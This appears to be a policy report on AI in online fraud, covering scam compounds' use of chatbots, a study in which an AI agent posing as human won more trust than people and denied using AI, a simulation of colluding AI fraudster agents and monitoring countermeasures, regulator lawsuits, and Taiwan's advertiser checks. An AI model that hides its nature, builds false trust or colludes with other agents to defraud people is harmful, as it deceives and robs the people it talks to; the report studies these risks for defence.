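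Workers in the compounds were already using AI by then. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that staff used ChatGPT in their daily operations, mainly to translate, improve the tone of messages and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, such as one worker using AI to keep several chats going at once. None described a compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

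Squire's prices suggest that this advantage may not last. A month of daily messages costs much more than a marketplace chat, partly because the model must reprocess the long conversation for each reply. Suppose it cost a thousand times as much, or about $15 per target. If only one target in a hundred paid, the conversations would cost $1,500 per victim, and victims of romance-baiting frequently lose tens of thousands of dollars.

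Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and asked them to message two strangers on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One stranger was a person and the other was an agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the volunteers believed both were human. Both strangers followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' training material, but without romance. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished.

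The agent got 46% of the volunteers to comply, compared with 18% for the human partners, or roughly ten people versus four. Volunteers also gave the agent higher scores on trust questionnaires. The difference in overall trust was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the differences on two individual scales, reliability and online trust, were not. Volunteers sent the agent 70% to 80% of all their messages, and some praised it as a good listener. One had asked whether the partner was using AI and accepted the denial.

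The percentages make the comparison with human scammers look stronger than it is. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did the job as part of their regular duties, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some of the gap could come from the apps. Installing a free app is also far less risky than sending money, so the 46% does not predict how many victims would pay.

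Other features of the trial could have made the agent look weaker than it would be in a real scam. The volunteers were probably better with technology than typical victims, and seven days is a short time to build a friendship. But the study paid people a small sum and told them to keep talking, so it cannot show how many strangers would have answered the first message. Its best-supported finding is only that an agent can keep up a human identity for a week and that many people like talking to it.

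The same study tested whether software could detect such conversations. The researchers used AI to generate 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, covering first contact and trust-building, and had experts check a sample. They ran three widely used content filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, on every message. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the dialogues, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating a playful compliment as harassment, so none of the scams was correctly detected.

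OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly look for abusive language, so they were unlikely to catch a politely worded scam. Meta's filter did well on scams with obvious signs, flagging nearly 98% of fake tax demands and 76% of online-shopping scams. Romance-baiting has few such signs before someone mentions an investment, and a filter strict enough to catch it that early would also flag real friendships. A platform can look for other evidence, such as one account sending similar messages to hundreds of strangers, but these tests did not include that kind of evidence.

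### Agents that work as a gang

Scam gangs also use accomplices, who pose as satisfied customers or separately approach the same victim. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on a social network where every user was an AI agent. The network had 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, who could post, comment, send private messages and plan together in secret. A fraud succeeded when an ordinary user agreed to send money.

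When the model DeepSeek-R1 ran the fraudsters, 41 of the 100 users lost money. When the researchers stopped the fraudsters from planning together, the number fell to 17. Most other models defrauded far fewer users, even some that were equally persuasive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64% of its private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's 60%, but defrauded only 17 users. DeepSeek-R1 reached more people because its agents commented far more often and promoted one another's posts, so the network's recommendation system kept showing those posts to new users.

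The choice of model for the victims mattered at least as much as the choice for the fraudsters. In another test, with fraudsters run by the model DeepSeek-V3, 11 of 100 simulated users lost money when a fairly weak model played the users. The number fell to four with a larger version of that model and to one with DeepSeek-V3. The 41% could therefore have been much lower with better simulated victims, and it is not an estimate of how often people would lose money. It is more informative about scams in which an AI agent is the victim, because a business that lets a cheap, weak model handle its payments may lose money that a stronger one would have kept.

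Ren and colleagues also tried three countermeasures against the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters. Warning labels on posts and chats cut victims from 15 to 10, but the fraudsters' success rate in private conversations rose slightly. A monitoring agent that removed suspicious accounts cut victims to three. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and removed no ordinary users. When all the ordinary users shared warnings with one another, only two lost money.

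With no countermeasure, the same pairing of models produced 11, 12 and 15 victims in different experiments, so a fall of a few victims may be chance, but a fall from 15 to two or three probably is not. The removals' success would be harder to repeat on a real platform, where a fraudster can return with a new account.

### AI in real scams in 2026

In published cases from 2026, AI does part of the work and people do the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Social media advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent people on to Telegram. There, human staff and automated replies continued the conversation until a human "mentor" took over and demanded larger and larger payments for supposed tasks. The mentors used ChatGPT to write and translate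 their messages.

OpenAI thinks this network probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, including their own reports of targets and income, and it could not check those figures. The division of labour is better documented. Software handled the early conversation and people handled the money, which matches what the compound insiders described.

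A second network, around the Cambodian city of Poipet, relied even more on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the network used ChatGPT to create false identities and to write and translate messages for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. It also used ChatGPT to advertise jobs and to record workers' debts, fines and pay deductions. If the network had automated its conversations, it would have had less need to recruit and control workers.

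Evidence from outside the AI companies supports the same conclusion. Eric Huber, a fraud specialist at TD Bank, demonstrated software from scam compounds at a security conference in August 2026. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes translation programs, reply generators and a customer database that sets workers' daily contact targets. Huber stressed that these tools help the workers but do not run the scam for them.

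The closest documented case to one person running a crypto fraud with AI is one of the least profitable. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, the operator used AI models to write posts, manage servers and power a chatbot. Trend Micro confirmed that the operator emptied at least one victim's crypto wallet, but a planned token sale collapsed before it raised meaningful money, and the chatbot was not working when the researchers examined it. The channel had existed for more than four years before the operator turned to AI, so it already had an audience.

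Criminals already let AI agents do more in hacking than in scams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical, but they show that agents can sustain long criminal operations. Scam gangs may still rely on people as much because forced labour is cheap as because of any limits in the software.

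None of the scam cases involves an agent that found a victim, built trust and collected the money without human help. This is weak evidence that no such scam exists, because AI companies mainly see accounts on their own services. A gang running an open-weight model on its own computers could escape their notice, and its victims might never suspect they had been talking to software.

### The inputs that remain scarce

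Scams need more than conversation. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, identifies six factors that help scam centres grow: networks of criminal groups, technology, money, political protection, people and geopolitics. Cheap AI conversation replaces some of the people. It could also make political protection less important, because a gang without a building full of captive workers needs fewer officials to ignore it.

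Access to victims would still be limited. An agent that can hold a million conversations needs a million people to answer it, and it would have to reach them mostly through platforms that can remove its account or reject its advertisements. OpenAI concluded that targeted advertisements were a key reason the fake dating service attracted victims. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (le Roux, 2026), a study for the research company Graphika, describes a similar operation that uses AI-generated dating profiles to lead people from social platforms into a scam run by Chinese operators. AI makes the profiles cheaper to produce, but the scammers still need the platforms to show them to people.

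Scammers also need somewhere to receive the money. Identity checks make bank and exchange accounts harder to get, though AI is weakening those checks. Huber demonstrated that someone can open a bank account with a real person's name and a fake face using less than $300 of equipment and personal data, according to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026). Some of the equipment is reusable, so later accounts would cost less. How hard accounts are to get will depend on whether banks and exchanges can improve their checks as quickly as the fakes improve.

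Few people are currently skilled enough for the final stage of a scam, when the gang extracts large sums. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs assign this stage to their best staff because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The researchers expect this to continue even after AI takes over the earlier stages, but no experiment has tested it. Squire's sellers asked for at most $70, and the volunteers in the WhatsApp trial only had to install an app. Convincing fake trading sites are already cheap; one trafficking survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200.

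The importance of each input depends on the size of the fraud. A rule that raised the price of a usable account from $70 to $200 would add $130 to a delivery-fee scammer's costs, the price of 8,600 AI conversations, and could make the scam unprofitable if accounts do not last long. The same rule would barely affect a romance-baiting gang that takes $50,000 from one victim, for which the more serious obstacle is a bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer that blocks or freezes the money.

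## The SEC's cases against token offerings and false AI claims

The SEC has sued crypto sellers for more than a decade, and it now uses the same laws against people who lie to investors about AI. A platform can close a scammer's account without knowing who the scammer is, but a lawsuit needs a defendant, and it returns money only if the defendant still has some.

The SEC cannot imprison anyone, although prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the same conduct. It can sue in federal court or bring a case within the agency, and it usually asks for an order to stop the conduct, a fine, and the return of the profits (disgorgement). Cornerstone Research, in *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, counted 207 crypto cases from the first in July 2013 to the end of 2024, 135 of them in court.

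### The DAO Report and the two kinds of charge

American law requires anyone selling a security to the public to register the sale with the SEC and publish information about the business, unless an exemption applies. Securities include shares, bonds and "investment contracts". The Supreme Court defined investment contracts in 1946, in a case about a company called Howey that sold strips of a Florida orange grove and offered to tend the trees for the buyers. An investment contract exists when people put money into a shared venture and expect a profit mainly from someone else's work.

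In 2017 start-ups were raising large sums through token offerings, in which they sold a new crypto token to the public. Many described their tokens as a way to pay for a future service, to try to stay outside securities law. That July the SEC published its DAO Report, about a fund that ran as code on the Ethereum blockchain. Buyers had paid for tokens hoping to share the profits from projects the fund would finance. The SEC concluded that the tokens were investment contracts, though it sued nobody over them. The SEC (2017) said that the status of any other offering would depend on its economic facts, "regardless of the terminology or technology used". The same reasoning would cover a fund that uses an AI agent to make its trades.

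After the report, the SEC could bring two charges against a token seller. To prove an unregistered sale, it must show that the seller offered a security to the public without registration or an exemption. The seller's honesty is irrelevant, and much of the evidence is on the seller's website. To prove fraud, the SEC must show that the seller misled investors about something important, and usually that it did so knowingly or recklessly. This often takes bank records, internal messages or witnesses. The SEC can therefore bring a registration charge before anyone has lost money, but that charge can also be brought against honest start-ups.

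### What the token cases achieved

The SEC brought 94 cases over unregistered token offerings between 2017 and 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's yearly counts, and also alleged fraud in 59 of them. Only 11 of the cases date from the boom years of 2017 and 2018. By one estimate, 3,250 offerings took place in those two years, or about 300 for every case.

Some cases over the boom came later. In August 2022 Bloom Protocol settled charges over an offering that had ended in January 2018, agreeing to pay a $300,000 penalty, register its tokens and compensate investors. But Schlegelmilch, Newman and Wolfe argued in *SEC's Inaction Against Most Initial Coin Offerings Sends More Mixed Messages* that the SEC was running out of time to bring the rest. It has five years to seek money over an unregistered sale, and ten to recover profits from deliberate fraud. All three are lawyers at Debevoise,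 a firm that advises companies on SEC investigations, but that does not affect their calculation of the deadlines.

Courts and the SEC had ordered crypto defendants to pay about $7.84 billion by the end of 2024. Two cases account for almost three-quarters of it. One, against Terraform Labs, ended in a $4.55 billion settlement. The company's tokens had collapsed in 2022 and it was already bankrupt when it settled, so that sum is a poor measure of what investors got back. The other was against the messaging company Telegram, which had raised $1.7 billion for a new token. The SEC sued in October 2019, before Telegram had issued the token, and Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million fine. The suit recovered so much because Telegram was a real company that still had most of the money.

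### Whether offerings stopped or moved

Token sellers can register a company abroad as easily as binary options firms could move a call centre to Ukraine. To test whether the DAO Report drove sellers abroad, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted 2,276 token offerings from 2014 to 2021 by month and by the issuer's region. After July 2017, Europe's monthly count rose by about 14 more than the counts in seven other regions did.

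Much of that gap reflects Europe's head start, since it already had 43% of the offerings before the report (109 of 254). Its share afterwards was 50% (1,008 of 2,022). Europe's monthly count grew about sevenfold, from 2.6 to 18.7, while the other regions' grew a little more than fivefold. If Europe had grown at their rate, it would have had about 4.5 fewer offerings a month, which is a fairer estimate of the shift than 14. The researchers' models of proportional growth also showed a shift towards Europe.

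This shift is hard to attribute to the SEC. If American enforcement had driven issuers away, North America's count should have fallen relative to the other regions', but it rose by about 1.3 a month more than theirs. China and South Korea banned token offerings in September 2017, two months after the DAO Report, and their bans sent some projects, mainly poorly rated ones, to other countries. The researchers warn against strong causal claims and note that an issuer's recorded location may be only its legal address, so a project could register in Switzerland and keep selling to the same Americans.

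The study does not show whether the SEC deterred fraud either, because it counts honest and dishonest offerings together. A fall in the total could have meant that the report had scared off law-abiding start-ups but not fraudsters. A test of deterrence would need to count fraudulent offerings separately, and investigators identify many of those only years later.

### The retreat from registration cases

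Crypto companies complained for years that the SEC was making rules by suing people. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who often voted against these cases, said in April 2024 that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried".

Peirce's view prevailed after the change of administration in January 2025. The SEC replaced its Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit, which had grown to about 50 people, with a team of about 30, as Warminsky reported in *SEC replaces cryptocurrency fraud unit*. The new Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit has a wider remit, and the SEC (2025) listed fraud that uses AI and similar technologies as its first priority and crypto fraud as its fifth. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *SEC Announces New "Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit"* that the agency would stop bringing crypto cases that did not allege fraud.

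The SEC began 13 crypto cases in 2025, down from 33 in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*. It brought eight of the 13 under its new chair, Paul Atkins, and alleged fraud in all eight. It also dismissed seven older cases. Penalties fell to $142 million, less than 3% of the 2024 total. If the Terraform settlement is excluded from that total, penalties fell by about two-thirds.

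The SEC also brought fewer crypto cases alleging fraud, 24 in 2024 and at most 13 in 2025, so dropping the registration cases did not lead to more fraud cases, at least in the first year. Part of the fall reflects an agency-wide slowdown. Debevoise's *SEC's Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026) describes a significant decline in all enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year, from a total that was already the lowest in a decade.

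The dismissals continued in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for March 2026* lists CLS Global, Gotbit and ZM Quant among the defendants in dropped cases. The SEC had accused these firms of faking trading activity to make tokens look popular, which is much closer to fraud than failing to register. Criminal prosecutors had also pursued some of the same firms, so some of the conduct was still punished.

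### Nate, Air AI and the AI investment clubs

Existing fraud law already covers false claims about AI. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the start-up Nate, with fraud. Nate's app offered to complete purchases on any shopping site after a single tap, and Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the AI completed effectively none of the purchases, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand.

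Shoppers could not easily have told whether purchases were automated, because their goods were ordered either way. A dashboard inside the company showed the automation rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that he had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete test purchases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The alleged victims are the investors, who put in more than $40 million. Shopping agents like the one he described now exist, but this would be no defence, since liability depends on whether the claim was true when he made it.

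In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Air AI for allegedly deceiving its customers. Air AI sold a "conversational AI" that would supposedly replace sales and customer service staff. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), customers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for coaching and software, or up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the AI. The company promised a refund to anyone who did not earn back two or three times the price within a set number of months. The FTC alleges that the software was faulty, that the company never delivered one promised tool, and that it rarely paid the refunds.

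The FTC can act against Air AI without showing that it sold a security, because the agency enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and a rule on "business opportunities" that requires sellers to give buyers a disclosure document and evidence for any earnings they promise. Failing to provide them is a violation even if the product works. This resembles a registration charge and gives the FTC an easier case against people who sell AI agents as a way to make money.

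In the SEC's case against three supposed crypto trading platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, AI served mostly as advertising. Social media advertisements, many with deepfakes of well-known financiers, led people to investment clubs on WhatsApp. According to The Hacker News (2025), each club had a "professor" who commented on the markets and an "assistant" who dealt with members. They recommended trades supposedly based on AI-generated "signals", and invented members posted screenshots of their winnings. The clubs then sent people to the three platforms, where no trading took place, and the operators charged fees to anyone who tried to withdraw money. Investors lost at least $14 million, according to the SEC (2025).

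The method closely resembles romance-baiting, but it relies on professional authority instead of affection. The SEC brought its first cases over relationship investment scams only in September 2024, against people and companies behind two fake platforms called NanoBit and CoinW6. An AI agent could easily play the professor, the assistant and all the admiring members, and the charges would be the same whoever wrote the messages.

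### How long the lawsuits took

Fraud cases tend to come after the money is gone, as the dates in four cases show. All four rest on allegations.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Suit | Months from start to suit | Months from end to suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Spring 2019 to December 2022 | April 2025 | About 72 | 28 |
| Nathan Fuller | October 2022 to mid-2024 | May 2026 | 43 | About 23 |
| Air AI | From February 2023 | August 2025 | 30 | Still selling |
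| Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor | January 2024 to January 2025 | December 2025 | 23 | 11 |

Fuller, who lives in Texas, raised about $12.3 million by selling shares in a crypto trading venture that would supposedly use AI bots. The SEC (2026) says Fuller promised some investors guaranteed profits of more than 100% in as little as 21 days, and that the bots did not work as described. InvestmentNews' *SEC sues Texas man over alleged $12.3 million AI crypto scheme* (2026) reports that the roughly 150 investors lived in nine states and two foreign countries. Fuller allegedly spent at least $6.2 million on personal expenses and used about $5.5 million to pay earlier investors, together 95% of the money raised, so there may be little left to recover from the scheme itself.

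The SEC charged Fuller with both fraud and selling unregistered securities, so it still brings registration charges. In principle it could have brought the registration charge years earlier, without proving anything about the bots, but it filed both charges together, 43 months after the first sales. The registration charge is quick to prove, but that saves time only if someone notices the sales and acts on them.

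Of the four cases, the SEC sued soonest after the conduct began in Morocoin, but the clubs had stopped 11 months before it sued, so the suit cannot have ended the scheme. Cirkor had lost its legal status as a company two months before the suit. By the time the SEC sued, the companies had taken down their websites or had almost no presence online, according to The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million*. The seven defendants are all companies or organisations, and the SEC named no individuals.

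Much of the money had already left the country. One Morocoin investor sent more than $1 million to accounts in China and Hong Kong in seven transfers, and a Cirkor investor sent over $1.4 million to a bank in Indonesia. Together they lost about a sixth of the $14 million. Regulators in Washington state and Arkansas had received complaints about several of the companies before the SEC sued, so part of the delay came from turning complaints into a case.

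Suits also take time to resolve. Half of the crypto cases that had ended in court by 2024 took more than 323 days, not counting 51 cases that were still open. At that pace, someone who paid Morocoin's operators in January 2024 would wait almost three years for a judgment, and might still not be paid.

The SEC can move faster when it finds money it can freeze. In August 2019, for example, it obtained a freeze on $8 million of assets in an alleged token fraud. Such orders depend on finding the money in a bank or company that obeys American courts, and some 11 months after a scheme has ended, the account will usually be empty.

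### Which AI-agent scams a lawsuit can reach

Supporters of lawsuits cite legal precedent as well as the money recovered. Court rulings settle what the law means for everyone else, although they can go against the SEC. In 2023, for example, a judge ruled that Ripple's sales of its XRP token to institutions were unregistered securities sales but that its sales on exchanges were not. The token industry needed such rulings because the legal status of tokens was in doubt. Precedent matters less for AI fraud, since nobody disputes that it is illegal to invent profits or pass off a call centre as software.

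Recovering money for victims is sometimes a weak argument for enforcement. Air AI settled in March 2026, seven months after the FTC sued. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended nearly all of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They will turn over $50,000, about a quarter of a cent per dollar of the roughly $19 million customers allegedly lost. That payment may matter less than the settlement's ban on their selling business opportunities, which could protect future customers.

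Lawsuits may also keep legitimate firms honest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Regulation of Initial Coin Offerings Shifted* (2018) argued that without enforcement both investors and entrepreneurs would probably have faced more uncertainty. The FTC (2025) said when it announced the Air AI case that false promises about AI also discourage legitimate businesses from adopting it. A start-up that wants more funding and has lawyers who read the Nate indictment has good reason to check its claims about automation, but someone who forms a company in order to abandon it faces no comparable pressure.

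Lawsuits therefore work best against scams in which the fraudster sells a false AI agent under a real name, from a country where a court can act. Saniger, Fuller and the owners of Air AI are examples. Which agency can sue depends on how the seller structures the product. A fund that pools customers' money and lets an agent trade it is probably an investment contract, which the SEC can police. A subscription to a trading agent that customers run on their own accounts may not be one, because there is no shared venture, but a false claim about the agent could still be a deceptive practice under the FTC's rules.

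When an agent runs the scam, a person or company behind it remains legally responsible, but investigators have to find them. In the Morocoin case, the SEC followed shell companies, bank accounts and wallets to accounts that Chinese or Burmese people held in Southeast Asia, but did not identify an individual to sue. The same kind of trail would exist if software wrote every message. Software would also let the same operators run more clubs at once, each under a new company name, while the agency would still have to build each case separately. Cornerstone Research found that an average of 8.3 SEC attorneys worked on each crypto case begun under the previous chair. Attorneys work on several cases at once and regional offices help, as the Fort Worth office did with Fuller, but a unit of about 30 cannot keep pace with operators who need only a new name and a new website.

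Securities law is of little use when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying a fake invoice or buying from a fake shop, because nobody has sold an investment. The FTC could sue the company that supplied the agent if the company had falsely advertised protection against such tricks, but the suit would not make the thief easier to find.

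## Taiwan's identity checks on advertisers

Scammers beyond the reach of any court still have to find victims, and many do so through paid advertisements. In 2018 the platforms tried to keep them out by banning advertisements for the products themselves. Facebook stopped accepting advertisements for cryptocurrencies, token offerings and binary options in January, and Google began a similar ban in June. By the end of June Facebook was again accepting crypto advertisers, provided they applied in advance and listed any licences they held. In October Google readmitted regulated exchanges in the United States and Japan, though both companies still banned advertisements for token offerings. Crypto prices fell steeply that year, so it is hard to tell how much fraud the bans prevented.

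Taiwan has gone much further in checking advertisers' identities. Its law requires the largest platforms to verify everyone who advertises there, whatever the product. Taiwan is also a rare case with results from both the government and inside a company that had to comply.

### From financial advertisers to every advertiser

By 2023, Facebook users in Taiwan were seeing investment advertisements that falsely used the names of well-known financiers, such as the chairman of Cathay Financial Holding. The financial regulator proposed requiring anyone who places a financial advertisement online to use their real name (Taipei Times, 2023). Platforms would be liable for losses caused by fraudulent advertisements.

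Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators also told Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later the regulators were still dissatisfied. The fullest account of these events is by Horwitz (2025), a Reuters reporter who reviewed internal Meta documents.

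A rule for financial advertisers also depends on platforms recognising which advertisements are financial. Police found that many of the scam advertisements promised lessons from investment "masters", and a platform could easily class these as education.

In July 2024 Taiwan enacted a broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. The Taiwanese law firm Winkler Partners explains its terms in the guide *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The act covers Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging app Line. Since 1 January 2025 these platforms have had to verify and disclose the identity of each advertisement's publisher and of whoever pays for it. They can choose a verification method that suits the risk, such as a digital signature, a match with a bank account or a one-time password. These methods differ greatly in strength. A one-time password, for example, may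 prove only that someone controls a phone.

When the police or the Ministry of Digital Affairs report a suspected scam, the platform has 24 hours to remove it and must suspend the account. A platform that fails to comply may have to compensate victims jointly with the scammer. Fines range from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $6,900 to $345,000), and in serious cases the government can restrict access to the platform.

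### A fine for every advertisement

Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then hurried to verify advertisers before the deadlines.

The threat worked because the possible fines were large compared with Meta's sales in Taiwan. Meta estimated that 18% of its advertising there, worth about $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. That implies total sales of about $1.9 billion a year, which fines for some 10,600 advertisements would have equaled. According to a Taipei Times editorial (2025), police counted 119,181 fake investment advertisements on Facebook in 2024. If a tenth of that number had appeared unverified under the new rule, the fines would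 have exceeded a year's sales.

The actual fines were far smaller. TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025) describes a penalty of NT$15 million for 23 cases, or about $22,000 each, an eighth of the threatened sum. According to the ministry, Meta's fines for 2025 came to about $590,000, roughly 0.03% of its annual sales in Taiwan. The threat had made Meta consider its position in the whole market, but the company paid very little once it complied.

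### Why one count fell by 96% and another by 29%

In late 2025 the ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% over the previous year and impersonation of real people by 94%. Meta's tests found that verification had immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore.

More recent figures from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) show an even wider gap, and police figures differ again. Taiwan News reported that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, and the Taipei Times (2025) gave 26,074 for Meta in the second quarter. TVBS cites monthly loss totals that Taiwan's premier presented to parliament.

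| What was counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam advertisements found by the ministry's scans, per week | 77,484 (2024 peak) | About 388 (June 2026) | −99% |
| Impersonation advertisements found by the ministry's scans, per week | 38,139 (2024 peak) | About 670 (June 2026) | −98% |
| Scam advertisements in Meta's tests of verification | – | – | Up to −29% |
| Scam advertisements on Facebook or Meta's platforms in police counts, per quarter | About 29,800 (2024 average) | About 32,000 (first half of 2025) | +8% |
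| Reported fraud losses, per month | NT$13.1 billion (August 2024) | NT$8.1 billion (July 2025) | −38% |

The ministry measures from the worst week of 2024, so part of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Its percentage also includes the effects of everything else Taiwan did after that week. Besides verifying advertisers, the government scanned advertisements with its own AI system, opened a website where the public could report scams, and required faster removals. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry credited AI scanning when fake celebrity advertisements fell from more than 30,000 a week to under 1,000. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an analysis from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, attributes Taiwan's success to several things, including coordination between agencies and cooperation with companies. Meta's tests are a better guide to the effect of verification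 alone, at least at first.

The two percentages can both be right. If verification stopped 29 of every 100 scam advertisements, the other measures would have to stop 67 of the remaining 71 to produce the ministry's 96% fall. That is a large share, but those measures had more than a year to work, and the ministry counts only the high-risk types of advertisement that its system looks for.

The choice of which types of advertisement to count may also make the result look better than it is. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, platforms train their own AI filters on the fraud patterns that the government reports. The filters should therefore become best at removing the kinds of advertisement that the ministry counts, while a scam with a new pattern could escape both the filters and the count.

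The police figures have the opposite weakness, because removals rise when officers search harder or the platform responds faster. The 8% increase therefore does not mean that people saw more scams, though it does mean that scammers were still trying. Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, including 3.1 million in the last six and a half months. Monthly removals averaged about 480,000 in 2026, up from 355,000 before. Either scammers were submitting more scam advertisements or Meta was catching a larger share.

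The fall in losses is the best evidence that Taiwan's measures helped people, although it covers all telecom and online fraud, and banks, shops and the postal service also contributed to it. The fall has continued, with losses in July 2026 71% lower than in August 2024, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026).

### Blocked in Taiwan, shown elsewhere

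Meta's documents also show that the blocked advertisements ran in other countries instead. An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's software decides where to show the advertisements as it spends the budget. When the new rule kept an unverified campaign out of Taiwan, the software showed its advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. A March 2025 document described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and noted that the harm would move too.

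Binary options firms had to open offices abroad to escape Israel's ban, but under Taiwan's checks the displacement was automatic, and a scammer might not have noticed it.

The net effect depends on how much of the blocked spending moved elsewhere and what advertising cost there, neither of which Reuters reports. The following illustrative calculation assumes that people in Taiwan see scam advertisements 1,000 times a week and that verification prevents 290 of those views, in line with the best result in Meta's tests.

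| Share of blocked spending that moves abroad | Change in views worldwide if advertising costs the same abroad | Change in views worldwide if it costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | −290 | −290 |
| Half | −145 | 0 |
| 80% | −58 | +174 |

People in Taiwan see 290 fewer views in every case, but the worldwide total can rise because the same budget buys more views in countries where ads cost less. The first row is unrealistic because Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. More views need not mean larger losses, since victims in poorer countries may have less to lose.

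Scam advertisements can be rerouted only while other countries accept unverified advertisers. Meta's staff concluded that unless the company enforced verification globally, it would be moving scams to other countries, and they warned that regulators there would probably crack down. The rule was still worthwhile for Taiwan, and a similar rule in a large market such as the EU would leave far fewer places for the advertisements to go.

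### How Meta cleaned up Japan's search results

Japan considered a similar rule in 2024, and its experience shows how a company can distort the measure regulators use. Meta feared that the government would make it verify all advertisers. Its staff had noticed that Japanese regulators checked for scams by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements. They repeatedly searched it for the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often looked up, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100, and in the last four days none. A prominent legislator publicly welcomed the decline, and Japan did not impose the rule.

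Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Meta did remove the ones its staff found, but the searches no longer showed how many scams remained under other names and keywords, and the staff had set out to make scam advertisements "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

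Meta added the method to a "playbook" for delaying regulation, and used it in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Horwitz does not list Taiwan among these markets, and the ministry there runs its own scans. Still, a regulator that wants a count no platform can manipulate would do better to ask a random sample of users to record the advertisements they see. It could also ask fraud victims where they first encountered the scam. Interior ministry statistics on where victims encountered scams link Meta's platforms to 14,073 fraud cases in the first four months of 2026, which they give as 84% of all cases. That presumably means all cases that began on an identified platform, because Taiwan records far more fraud cases than this share implies.

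### What verification would cost Meta

Meta estimated that it could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and blocking those who stayed unverified could cost up to another 4.8% of its total revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

Some of the lost money would come from honest businesses that did not bother to verify, but much would come from fraud. Another internal estimate put Meta's revenue from the scam advertisements it considered "higher risk" at $7 billion a year, while the company expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion. It decided to accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Taiwan's threat worked because the fine grew with every advertisement, whereas Meta could treat a single fine as a cost of doing business.

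Stone disputes that Meta has tried to stall regulators. He calls verification "not a silver bullet" and says it works best alongside other, more effective tools. His view is more consistent with Meta's 29% figure than with the ministry's 96%. In another internal analysis, which partly supports him, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details, so people willing to identify themselves still produced a good deal of it.

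Stone also points to a 50% fall in user reports of scams over a year. This is weaker evidence, because users may stop reporting scams if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about fraudulent messages.

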